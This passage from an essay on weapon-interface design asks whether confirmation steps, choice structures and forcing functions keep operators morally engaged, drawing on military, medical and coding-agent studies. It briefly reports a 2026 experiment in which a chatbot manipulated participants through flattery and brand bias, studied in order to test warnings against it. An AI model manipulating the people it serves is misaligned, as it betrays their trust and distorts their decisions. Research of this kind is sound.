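| What the researchers examined | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified | Significantly more at the early and middle checks, no clear difference late on |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
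| Warnings and radar illumination of possible threats | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Usefulness, as rated by the officers | 5.97 out of 7 |

These are good results from the right kind of participants, though eight teams is a small sample and the researchers could not separate the effects of the different panels. Morrison and colleagues also did not report the most important outcome, how often teams fired on neutral or friendly aircraft, even though the programme began because a crew had shot down an airliner. Officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way of avoiding such mistakes, but their opinions do not show that it reduced errors. Prompt defence would have helped the Stark, but it would have saved the airliner only if the officers had also become better at recognising what was not a threat.

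In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out a larger test to complete the programme, comparing eight six-person teams that had the display and special training with eight teams that had neither. The trained teams would need two days instead of one. The measures included how promptly and accurately each team went from detecting an aircraft to engaging it, how well its members worked together, and how much workload they felt, but not how responsible they felt.

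TADMUS had a moral purpose in the background, but it tested a way to help officers see situations accurately and did not try to make them care more.

### Designing autonomous weapons

Design choices matter even more for autonomous weapons because they can select and attack targets without further human action, which may leave the operator with no decision to make after launch. Some campaigners want to ban these weapons, while some ethicists believe that militaries may have a duty to develop them. In *Designed for Death*, Steven Umbrello seeks a position between the two. He uses value-sensitive design to examine what meaningful human control over such a weapon would require, and argues that this depends on context.

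The proposal rests on the idea that a weapon's design has moral significance even before anyone uses the weapon. Designers decide how long it can search, what counts as a target match and whether anyone can recall it. These decisions make some uses easy and others impossible, so ethical and legal concerns belong in the specification alongside range and cost.

The hard part is turning a value into something an engineer can build. A team that wants to preserve human control over a weapon that circles above a battlefield might require that an officer be able to cancel an attack until a few seconds before impact. That rule leads to requirements for the radio link, the warning the officer receives and what the weapon does if the link fails. Engineers can test each of these, but they can't test in the same way whether an officer with eight seconds and a blurred picture really has control. A team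 could meet every requirement and still build a system in which officers let attacks go ahead without really judging them.

Surveys can help identify values that a design team has overlooked, such as human dignity or trust, though few people who answer a questionnaire about autonomous weapons have used one. Their answers can guide the requirements, but only a trial with operators could establish whether those requirements keep them morally engaged.

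### Whose values win?

Value-sensitive design helps a team notice conflicts between values, but it has no agreed ranking for settling them. A commander wants a missile redirected within minutes, while a family near the new target would want someone to check it for as long as necessary. The controller may want enough emotional distance to sleep afterwards. A team that records all three wishes still has to choose between them, and the navy that pays for the software will probably make the final decision.

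Some of these conflicts are not open to negotiation, because the law already restricts harm to civilians. A designer can treat the legal rules as fixed limits and look for compromises within them. But the law leaves most of the difficult choices open, such as whether a controller should have two minutes or four, or whether to include a recommendation that speeds up good decisions and worsens some bad ones. A designer who uses the method can at least make the trade-off visible and record a reason that critics can dispute, as Cummings and Guerlain did when they left out the shaded circles.

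Indirect stakeholders are harder to consult. Civilians in an enemy country have more at stake than anyone else, but a design team is very unlikely to interview them, because of secrecy and hostility and because nobody knows years in advance whose street a missile will hit. A team could instead consult survivors of earlier strikes, refugees, aid workers or lawyers who investigate civilian deaths. They could describe things that officers might not think of, such as how a neighbourhood's routine changes during a war and when a building that looks empty is likely to be full.

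Substitutes can supply knowledge, but they can't consent for the people they represent. Many of the people under the missile would presumably ask the designers not to build it. If the decision to build has already been made, the designers can't accept that answer, however carefully they record it. Value-sensitive design could still lead a team to abandon a feature, or even the whole project, but only if the sponsor has agreed beforehand to allow this. Without that agreement, the consultation may mainly make the weapon seem respectable.

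The method could still help keep operators morally engaged despite these objections. Designers can easily consult operators, and could ask them at what point a decision stops feeling like their own. The objections are strongest against the broader claim that software built this way embodies the values of everyone it affects.

### Has a fielded weapon interface changed for moral reasons?

Engineers redesigned the real Tomahawk control system at least twice and evaluated both redesigns. *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design* (Kellmeyer and Osga, 2004) describes the first, which replaced menus organised by software function with a display organised around the steps of a strike. In a test with 21 American and British operators, the new layout cut the time spent finding the right screens from about 15 minutes to 11. Operators also completed nearly twice as many side tasks, which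 suggests that the main job demanded less of their attention.

Ten other operators then each worked alone through a 90-minute scenario that a team of four would normally have handled over several hours. Together they made 309 of 312 launches on time, and rated their workload as low to average. Using a single operator fits Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible in a decision, but the designers wanted smaller crews, lighter workloads and less training. They measured punctuality, awareness and workload, so we cannot tell from their results whether a lone operator felt more responsible for 30 launches than a member of a team would have. The operator might have had less time to think about each one.

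*User-Centered Design* (Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick, 2012) describes the later redesign, to which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory contributed between 2004 and 2010. Its specialists interviewed dozens of sailors and several trainers, then tested prototypes that ranged from whiteboard sketches to working software. In early tests, operators made fewer errors, launched more missiles on time and needed less help. The Navy planned to field the design in 2015.

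The redesign's sponsor had asked for greater combat effectiveness, lower workload and better situation awareness. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick mention that a system capable of killing people raises safety and security issues, but they list no moral aim or measure of responsibility. Their user-centred method leaves out people who will never use the system. When young sailors asked for controls like those of a games console, the main obstacles were old hardware and the need to work with other systems on the ship. Cummings had warned that a weapon interface should not resemble a video game because of how that might affect the person using it, but the account of the redesign does not mention this concern.

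TADMUS comes closer to a moral motive, because it grew out of wrongful deaths, but its published test used a prototype in a simulator. The Tomahawk redesigns were meant for real ships but had other goals. Neither programme changed a weapon interface already in service for a stated moral reason and then tested the effect on its operators. Such a case may exist outside the public record. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick could not publish examples from their analysis of the operators' tasks for security reasons, and a military that had removed a feature because it made killing too easy might also be reluctant to disclose it.

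## Do confirmation steps make operators deliberate?

Adding a confirmation step is a simple way to change a weapon interface for moral reasons, since it may require only a dialogue box. The operator has already chosen the action by then, so the step helps only if it prompts them to reconsider.

### Fisher's volunteer

In March 1981 Roger Fisher, an expert on negotiation, proposed a confirmation step that nobody could complete without thinking. An officer accompanies the American president with the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons. Fisher suggested implanting the code in a capsule beside the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher thought the jargon of war plans made the deaths feel remote, and he wanted the president to look at someone and realise what an innocent death is.

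Roger Fisher proposed that a president should have to kill a volunteer to get the nuclear launch codes. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the objection of his friends in the Pentagon that having to kill someone "would distort the President's judgment" and that he "might never push the button". Both sides expected the step to change what presidents did, but they disagreed about whether facing the volunteer would improve or impair a president's judgment.

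Psychological research gives Fisher's proposal some support. Slovic and Lin (2020) discuss it in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* alongside research on psychic numbing, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of victims. People feel strongly about one life at risk, but a threat to 88 lives feels much like a threat to 87, and concern can shrink as the number rises. Fisher's volunteer would confront the president with a single identifiable victim, the kind people feel most for.

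But the president would feel the same horror whether the missiles would kill a thousand soldiers in a desert or ten million people in cities. The step would make every launch harder without helping the president tell a justified launch from an unjustified one. It might also weaken deterrence, which Wellerstein thinks needs both cold logic and terror, because an enemy who believed that no president could use the knife would have less reason to fear a launch.

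Fisher also assumed that stronger feeling leads to restraint. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war with Iran. They chose between continuing a ground war that the United States would win and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons accepted a strike more readily as the expected number of American deaths rose. Support was also stronger among people with punitive attitudes, such as the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The participants only ticked an answer, so the experiments did not test Fisher's idea. But they suggest that a president who cared intensely about American troops, or who wanted revenge, might go through with the killing.

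### The two-person rule

Nuclear forces use a much milder safeguard, the two-person rule. The US *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) requires two people for certain work on nuclear weapons, so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, gives the example of missile silos, where a launch takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Crews may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, but a war-plan exercise does not count as an emergency.

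The two-person rule protects against a saboteur, an unstable officer or a careless mistake by one person, but not against a bad order that both officers obey. Fisher was worried about the president, who has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons under US Department of Defense policy. The rule therefore does not require a second person to agree to the president's decision.

In conventional targeting, a second confirmation can catch an error if the second officer knows or notices something the first does not. Two officers reading the same outdated record of the Minab school would probably both have approved the strike. Each might also have relied on the other to check the record. Cummings worried that responsibility weakens in groups in this way.

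### The responsibility advisor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes the most detailed confirmation procedure for a weapon. The procedure, a "responsibility advisor", is designed for robots that can attack without a person approving each shot. Companion software, the ethical governor, checks each possible attack and lets the robot fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, and the obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement. The advisor is meant to make sure that, before the robot sets out, a particular person understands these rules and accepts responsibility for them.

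On the first screen, operators enter their name, military identity number and the date of their latest training, which the software checks against a central record. They then choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. They can compare missions, read a mission's history or rehearse it in simulation.

The next screens present the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator clicks to confirm familiarity with each. The software then displays related cases from the news, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a relevance rating. Next, it uses the same format to show any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. On the last screen, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

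The design also lets an operator reverse any of the governor's decisions during the mission. The amount of confirmation an override requires depends on the direction of the reversal.

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | Confirmation during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The robot cannot fire | None |
| Do not fire | Override | The robot can fire | Two authorised people, after the operator has acknowledged each broken rule |
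| Fire | None | The robot can fire | None |
| Fire | Override | The robot cannot fire | None, and one operator can do it at once |

Overriding a prohibition would take two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The software would then notify military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system could err only by holding fire. If operators take direct control and are about to break a rule, they have to pull the trigger twice to fire, and a warning appears before the second pull.

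The best feature of this design is that an operator with a sudden doubt can stop an attack immediately, while one who wants to break a rule has to persuade somebody else and leave a record. But in an ordinary attack, where the governor permits fire and nobody objects, the operator confirms nothing about the particular target. The operator agreed to a set of rules by typing a name, before seeing any of the people the robot may kill under them. Operators may also find it harder to treat an attack as their own decision when the software has presented it as an obligation.

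To test whether the advisor was feasible, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions. The first recreated a 2006 incident in which Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on attacking them near cultural property. The second drew on footage of an American helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and then received an order to kill the one still alive. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners.

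The test showed that the software could put the right rules on the screen, but it could not show whether a real operator would read them or behave differently afterwards. Arkin and colleagues described experiments on that question as ongoing. They planned to compare how closely advised and unadvised users followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

### What repetition does to a prompt

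A weapon operator might see the advisor's screens every day, whereas no president would use Fisher's knife often enough to get used to it. People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and this can begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

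Some of the same researchers later tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps a day. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The students had been told to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos, and had passed a quiz on these instructions. Those whose warnings always looked the same saw only about five a day, but the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87 per cent at the start to 55 per cent at the end.

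Programmers who use AI coding agents confirm actions far more often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test in which testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14 per cent, according to the software vendor Hyrax, which was relaying Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Testers also missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so habituation can explain only part of the failure.

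An officer in a large air campaign could plausibly face 50 prompts in a day. If 20 officers split the job of confirming the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, each would have about 50 to confirm. Officers know that a wrong click may kill someone, so they would presumably start out more careful than people testing software. It is less clear that they would stay careful, because people can get used to prompts even when they care about the outcome.

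Hospital drug alerts offer evidence from trained professionals whose mistakes can also kill. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a year of warnings about dangerous drug combinations at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, about 92 per cent. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research that found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent across health systems. Clinicians seem to accept alerts less often when they receive more of them. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

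A doctor who overrides an alert may still have followed its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest, but others must have taken the advice and still prescribed both drugs. Doctors are also right to dismiss many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant on later review. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent and made staff more willing to accept them.

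### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018 a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt and sent the whole state a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes the incident for the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator.

At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to three officers. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but by mistake it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer chose the live-alert template from a menu that mixed live and test versions. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was worded the same for tests and real alerts, and did not show the alert message again. The officer confirmed at 8:07, and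 the agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the same alert systems.

The officer had practiced the procedure often. Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the agency had run six missile drills in the previous eight days. If the officer meant to send a test and picked the wrong template, habituation could explain the click, and a prompt that looked different for live alerts might have prevented it.

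But the officer told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that he was "100 percent sure" the threat was real. Wiley could not judge this account, because the officer had refused to speak to investigators. If it is true, paying closer attention to the prompt would not have stopped him. The prompt checked whether he meant to send the alert, and he did mean to, because he wrongly believed a missile was coming.

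A second person could have caught the mistake, because the other officers had heard the word "exercise". In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert. The agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and every test. Including tests keeps the procedure consistent, but frequent drills could make the second approval routine too.

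Weapon crews also rehearse far more often than they fire. If the confirmation screen is identical in exercises and real strikes, crews will practise confirming when nobody's life depends on it. A different screen for real strikes would reduce that risk, but it would make the exercises less realistic.

### What slows habituation?

Designers can make prompts rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 strikes in 100 are wrongful. If every strike triggers a prompt, 98 of the 100 prompts interrupt a sound decision. If software instead flags only 5 strikes, including one of the wrongful ones, one prompt in five concerns a wrongful strike, which gives operators a reason to take the prompts seriously. But the other wrongful strike goes ahead without a prompt, and operators may assume that a strike is sound because the software didn't flag it.

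Clinicians seem to pay more attention to medical alerts that are narrowly targeted. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts that appear only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent from 2020 to 2024. Of the 882 overrides, 845 involved patients who had taken such painkillers before, so many clinicians were probably weighing the patient's history. The study did not assign alerts at random, and clinicians may have accepted them as much for their content as for their rarity.

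For coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends approval only for risky actions, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Targeting software can't sort strikes by reversibility, because all of them are irreversible. It would have to use some other sign of risk, such as old intelligence or a school nearby.

Varying a warning's appearance also helps. In the three-week app experiment, some students saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation. Their rejection rate fell from 87 to 76 per cent, compared with a fall to 55 per cent among students whose warnings never changed. On a weapon display, though, a constantly changing layout could itself cause mistakes in combat.

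A third approach is to require an answer that the operator can't give without looking at the target. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of fraudulent links in emails, notes that people can get through forced delays and extra clicks without paying attention, and examines tasks that make them inspect the link itself. A targeting system might similarly require the operator to enter the date of the newest image of a building and describe what it shows. At Minab, this step might have exposed the outdated intelligence, whereas asking "Are you sure?" would not. Requiring a written reason for each strike would take more thought still.

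People who use coding agents may review substantial content more critically. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes, but only 3 per cent of its individual permission prompts. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests, as a hypothesis for future tests, that people review a request more closely when it previews the action's effects.

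These steps take effort as well as time. Most developers in that study found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload fell. Anthropic reports that teams using its automated reviewer completed about 25 per cent more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have differed from the others. In the test where people caught 14 per cent of the dangerous commands, the reviewer caught 89 per cent. A military that wanted only to reduce errors might therefore replace the operator's confirmation with a software check, but this would not help keep the operator morally engaged.

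There is much less evidence on confirmation steps under time pressure. The students in the app experiment chose when to do their daily task. Salatino's team gave cadets and officers as little as 4 seconds to decide, but tested AI advice rather than a confirmation step. In the painkiller data, emergency clinicians accepted 72 of 75 alerts, while those in family and internal medicine accepted 485 of 1,008. Hurried professionals can evidently heed a warning, though emergency patients may also have been less likely to have taken the drug before. For operators with seconds to decide, a question about the target's current use would probably help more than another click, but it would take longer to answer, and a delay can get people on their own side killed.

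## Does it help if operators must form their own judgement?

A confirmation step prompts operators to reconsider a choice they have already made. Designers can also intervene before the choice, by offering several options instead of one, withholding the computer's advice until the operator has reached a view, or asking a question that takes some thought to answer. These measures are based on the assumption that people treat a decision as their own when they helped make it.

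### Choosing actions for a drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Don't blame me*. They analysed the results of 274 adults recruited online, who each oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Late in each video, a sound warned of trouble, such as strong wind, a low battery or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. In the first nine videos, exactly one of the six actions would save the drone.

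A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or one, and the AI never removed the correct one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with one selectable action felt significantly less responsible than those in any other group. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they understood it less. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so a second option seems to have mattered far more than further ones.

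Cummings expected operators to shift blame onto the computer, but the evidence here is unclear. Faas and colleagues conclude that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, yet their detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

Participants with one action saved more drones and decided faster than the others. Cutting the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement overall. Faas, Bergs and colleagues had published other results from the same experiment in *Give Me a Choice* (2024). In one analysis, people with six actions started about 15 percentage points behind people with two, but the gap had closed by the ninth video.

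The 2024 paper also reports that people with one action felt less autonomous than everyone else, and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six did. Both gaps widened as the task went on. The session took about 40 minutes, so nobody knows whether the gaps would keep widening over months of shifts. People with one action did, though, find the task less taxing than people with four or six did.

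The experiment's design guaranteed the gain in accuracy, because the AI was always right and removing the other choices prevented mistakes. Real targeting software is sometimes wrong, and an operator given only one option could not then choose a better one. The result on responsibility is based on one question about one crash, in which nobody was hurt, and the participants had no training as overseers.

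The ratings are also harder to interpret because nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth video. People with one action who denied responsibility were largely right, while some of those with six may have blamed themselves for missing a solution that did not exist. Having options apparently made people feel responsible even when the options made no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. If an air force added a useless second button to a targeting screen, its operators might feel more responsible without having any more control, and they would be easy to blame for failures they could not have prevented.

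### What this implies for approve-or-reject screens

Participants who were offered one action could accept or reject it, much like an officer who receives one recommended target. They rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions (about 3 per cent), more often than any other group. Across all groups, the paper gives the number of rejections as 50 in one place and 44 in another, out of roughly 2,800 decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejection was rare because doing nothing could not save the drone.

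Rejecting a strike can save lives and be the best decision, as when the target is a school, so an approve-or-reject screen may leave an officer more real choice than the drone's single button did. That depends on the officer having enough information to judge the target and on commanders accepting rejections. If commanders treat each rejection as a failure, rejecting a target may seem as pointless as it did in the experiment.

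Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a person with an approve button will feel responsible for what follows. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) adds to this doubt by reporting that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they gave to a computer. An officer without that sense could still conclude on reflection that the strike was their own doing.

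A better screen might offer a second option that an officer could sensibly prefer, such as watching the building until the people inside have left. The drone experiment makes this idea plausible but did not test it.

### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that software can take away a commander's choice without anybody noticing. In his example, aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights one building. The software has already discarded the other candidates, so the commander can only approve the one on the screen.

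Talbert distinguishes the triage trap, in which people never see the alternatives, from automation bias, in which they can see them but give them too little weight. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had contrary evidence in front of them and trusted the computer anyway. Training officers to be sceptical can help with automation bias, but a sceptical officer still can't weigh a target that the software has filtered out.

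He describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed down its list, below more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. Anyone who relied on the software's top matches would have missed the role-player.

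Talbert's main remedy is therefore for military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also proposes four measures for the people who use the software.

If there are enough staff, the person who finds a target with AI should not also authorise the attack. Talbert notes that American dynamic targeting already works roughly this way, and suggests a short pause or a second check for small units. Separating the roles means a second person looks at the target afresh, but it goes against Cummings's advice to keep the number of people small. The second person may also assume that "the AI already checked that", which Talbert considers one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

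Software should also hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. A high score can anchor people, meaning it pulls their own estimate towards it. This is a mild measure, because the analyst still sees the recommendation and may anchor on that.

Before authorising a strike, the decision maker should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they cannot, they should delay the strike. This requirement could reveal that the decision maker has no reason, but not that their reason is false. An officer with an outdated record of the Minab school could have written a sensible sentence describing it as a military site.

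Finally, challenging a target should be as easy as approving it. If a challenge takes five clicks and approval takes one, busy officers will approve. Making challenges easier barely slows decisions on sound targets and adds no work for officers who have no doubts.

Talbert accepts that these steps take staff and time, and that some would be impractical in missile defence, where a few seconds can determine whether people survive. He also expects people under pressure to find workarounds or write their reasons mechanically, and thinks no interface will help if commanders reward only speed. His essay is based on experience and reports no trial of the measures.

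### Narrowing the options without removing the choice

Filtering does not always harm decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire, choosing which burning tile to tackle next. In the supported version, an AI faded out some tiles and the player had to choose among the rest.

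The AI scored each action from 0 to 1. Apart from a small random boost to the lower scores, it kept every action that satisfied:

score ≥ best score − ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much choice the player gets. If three tiles score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, the player can choose between the first two when ε is 0.2, among all three when it is 1, and only the best one when it is 0. The researchers designed an algorithm that tries different values of ε over many games and selects the one with the best average result.

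Players with this support scored about 30 per cent higher than players without it, and over 2 per cent higher than the AI playing alone. People can improve on the AI when they notice something it does not take into account. Participants in the drone experiment could not do better than the AI, because it was always right.

A short list might therefore improve decisions while leaving people enough choice to feel responsible, but the two experiments don't establish this because each supplies only half of the evidence. A player also can't choose a tile that the AI has faded out, which is the danger Talbert describes. In a targeting system, officers would need a way to see and reopen the options that the software had removed.

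### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking and makes a person reason about the case. Doctors, for example, use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people decide in general how much to trust the system and seldom examine each recommendation.

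They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

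| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent, so it did reduce over-reliance (following wrong advice). But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, and forcing did not improve performance overall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the lack of overall improvement to people also relying less on the AI when it was right. The figures in the table fit that explanation, since they imply that people with a forcing design were right on about 67 per cent of the questions where the AI was right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw its advice immediately.

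The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial judgement to a 30-second wait. People handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent. The rate for other people rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

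### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that the kind of question matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first proposed a plan and then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Answering both kinds was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which questions to use.

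A targeting system could ask an officer which assumptions a target nomination depends on. At Minab, one answer would have been that the site was still military, and somebody could then have checked that. Reviewing a writing plan is very different from approving a strike, but the question would be easy to try in an exercise.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a requirement closer to Talbert's one-sentence reason. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without warnings, participants followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0 per cent, not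 significantly different from either of the other two.

With 30 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the written reply. The experiment also differs from a real strike, where an officer's reason would stay on record for others to read and the stakes would be far higher. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that writing something down makes people resist bad advice.

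The most discouraging result comes from a 2026 psychiatry experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which 373 participants judged patients' risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias's influence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This task resembles targeting more than meal planning does, because it involves judging from incomplete evidence whether somebody is dangerous. A military that adopted forcing measures because of the 2021 experiment might therefore find that they do nothing.

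Changing the form of the advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Targeting software could similarly report what it has detected, such as a launcher beside a building, and leave the officer to decide what to do.

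### The risk of deciding too early

Asking people for a judgement before the advice appears protects them from being led by it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of consumer reviews, reports that the summaries influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often kept their opinion.

But the same stubbornness can make people ignore good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people disagreed with an AI. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer fell by about 42 per cent, after allowing for whether the AI and the person were right. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations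 more and accepted them more readily when these matched their own judgement.

An officer who has written "hostile" before seeing the software's assessment may dismiss a warning that the people in the picture are farmers. One safeguard would be to look again whenever the officer and the software disagree, whichever assessment supports the strike. This would take extra time only in disputed cases, but it would miss every case in which both made the same mistake.

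### Resisting bad advice and feeling responsible

Most of these experiments measured over-reliance, not felt responsibility. An operator might reject bad advice out of professional habit without thinking about the people it would have killed, or follow the software every time and still feel fully responsible. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who faced moral choices and saw an AI's reasoning described it as a guide to the correct answer, but did not feel they had given up control. One of them recalled "making this decision entirely on my own."

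In the drone experiment, the people who made the best decisions felt least responsible. A forcing step that helps operators catch errors might also make them feel more responsible, but the reduction in errors is not evidence that it does. Researchers could easily find out by including Faas and colleagues' question in the next forcing experiment.

Participants in most of these studies were members of the public who made low-stakes decisions alone. Professionals may put up with more effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects this in healthcare and law, whereas ordinary users tend to abandon demanding systems. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, doubt that results from one person using one AI apply to organisations with many layers, and warn that forcing steps may be useless or harmful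 when time is short. In a targeting process, the analyst who nominates a building may have time to form an independent judgement when the officer who approves the strike does not. If that officer sees the analyst's judgement only as a box on a screen, the officer is still just approving or rejecting a single option.

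## How much delay can targeting afford?

An extra minute of thought is far riskier with some targets than with others. Planners who nominate a fixed site, such as the rocket warehouse in Ekelhof's account, can study it for months, and it will still be there the next day. In dynamic targeting, a crew may have only minutes before a mobile launcher fires or drives away. In missile defence, a crew has seconds, and the people it protects may die if it acts too late.

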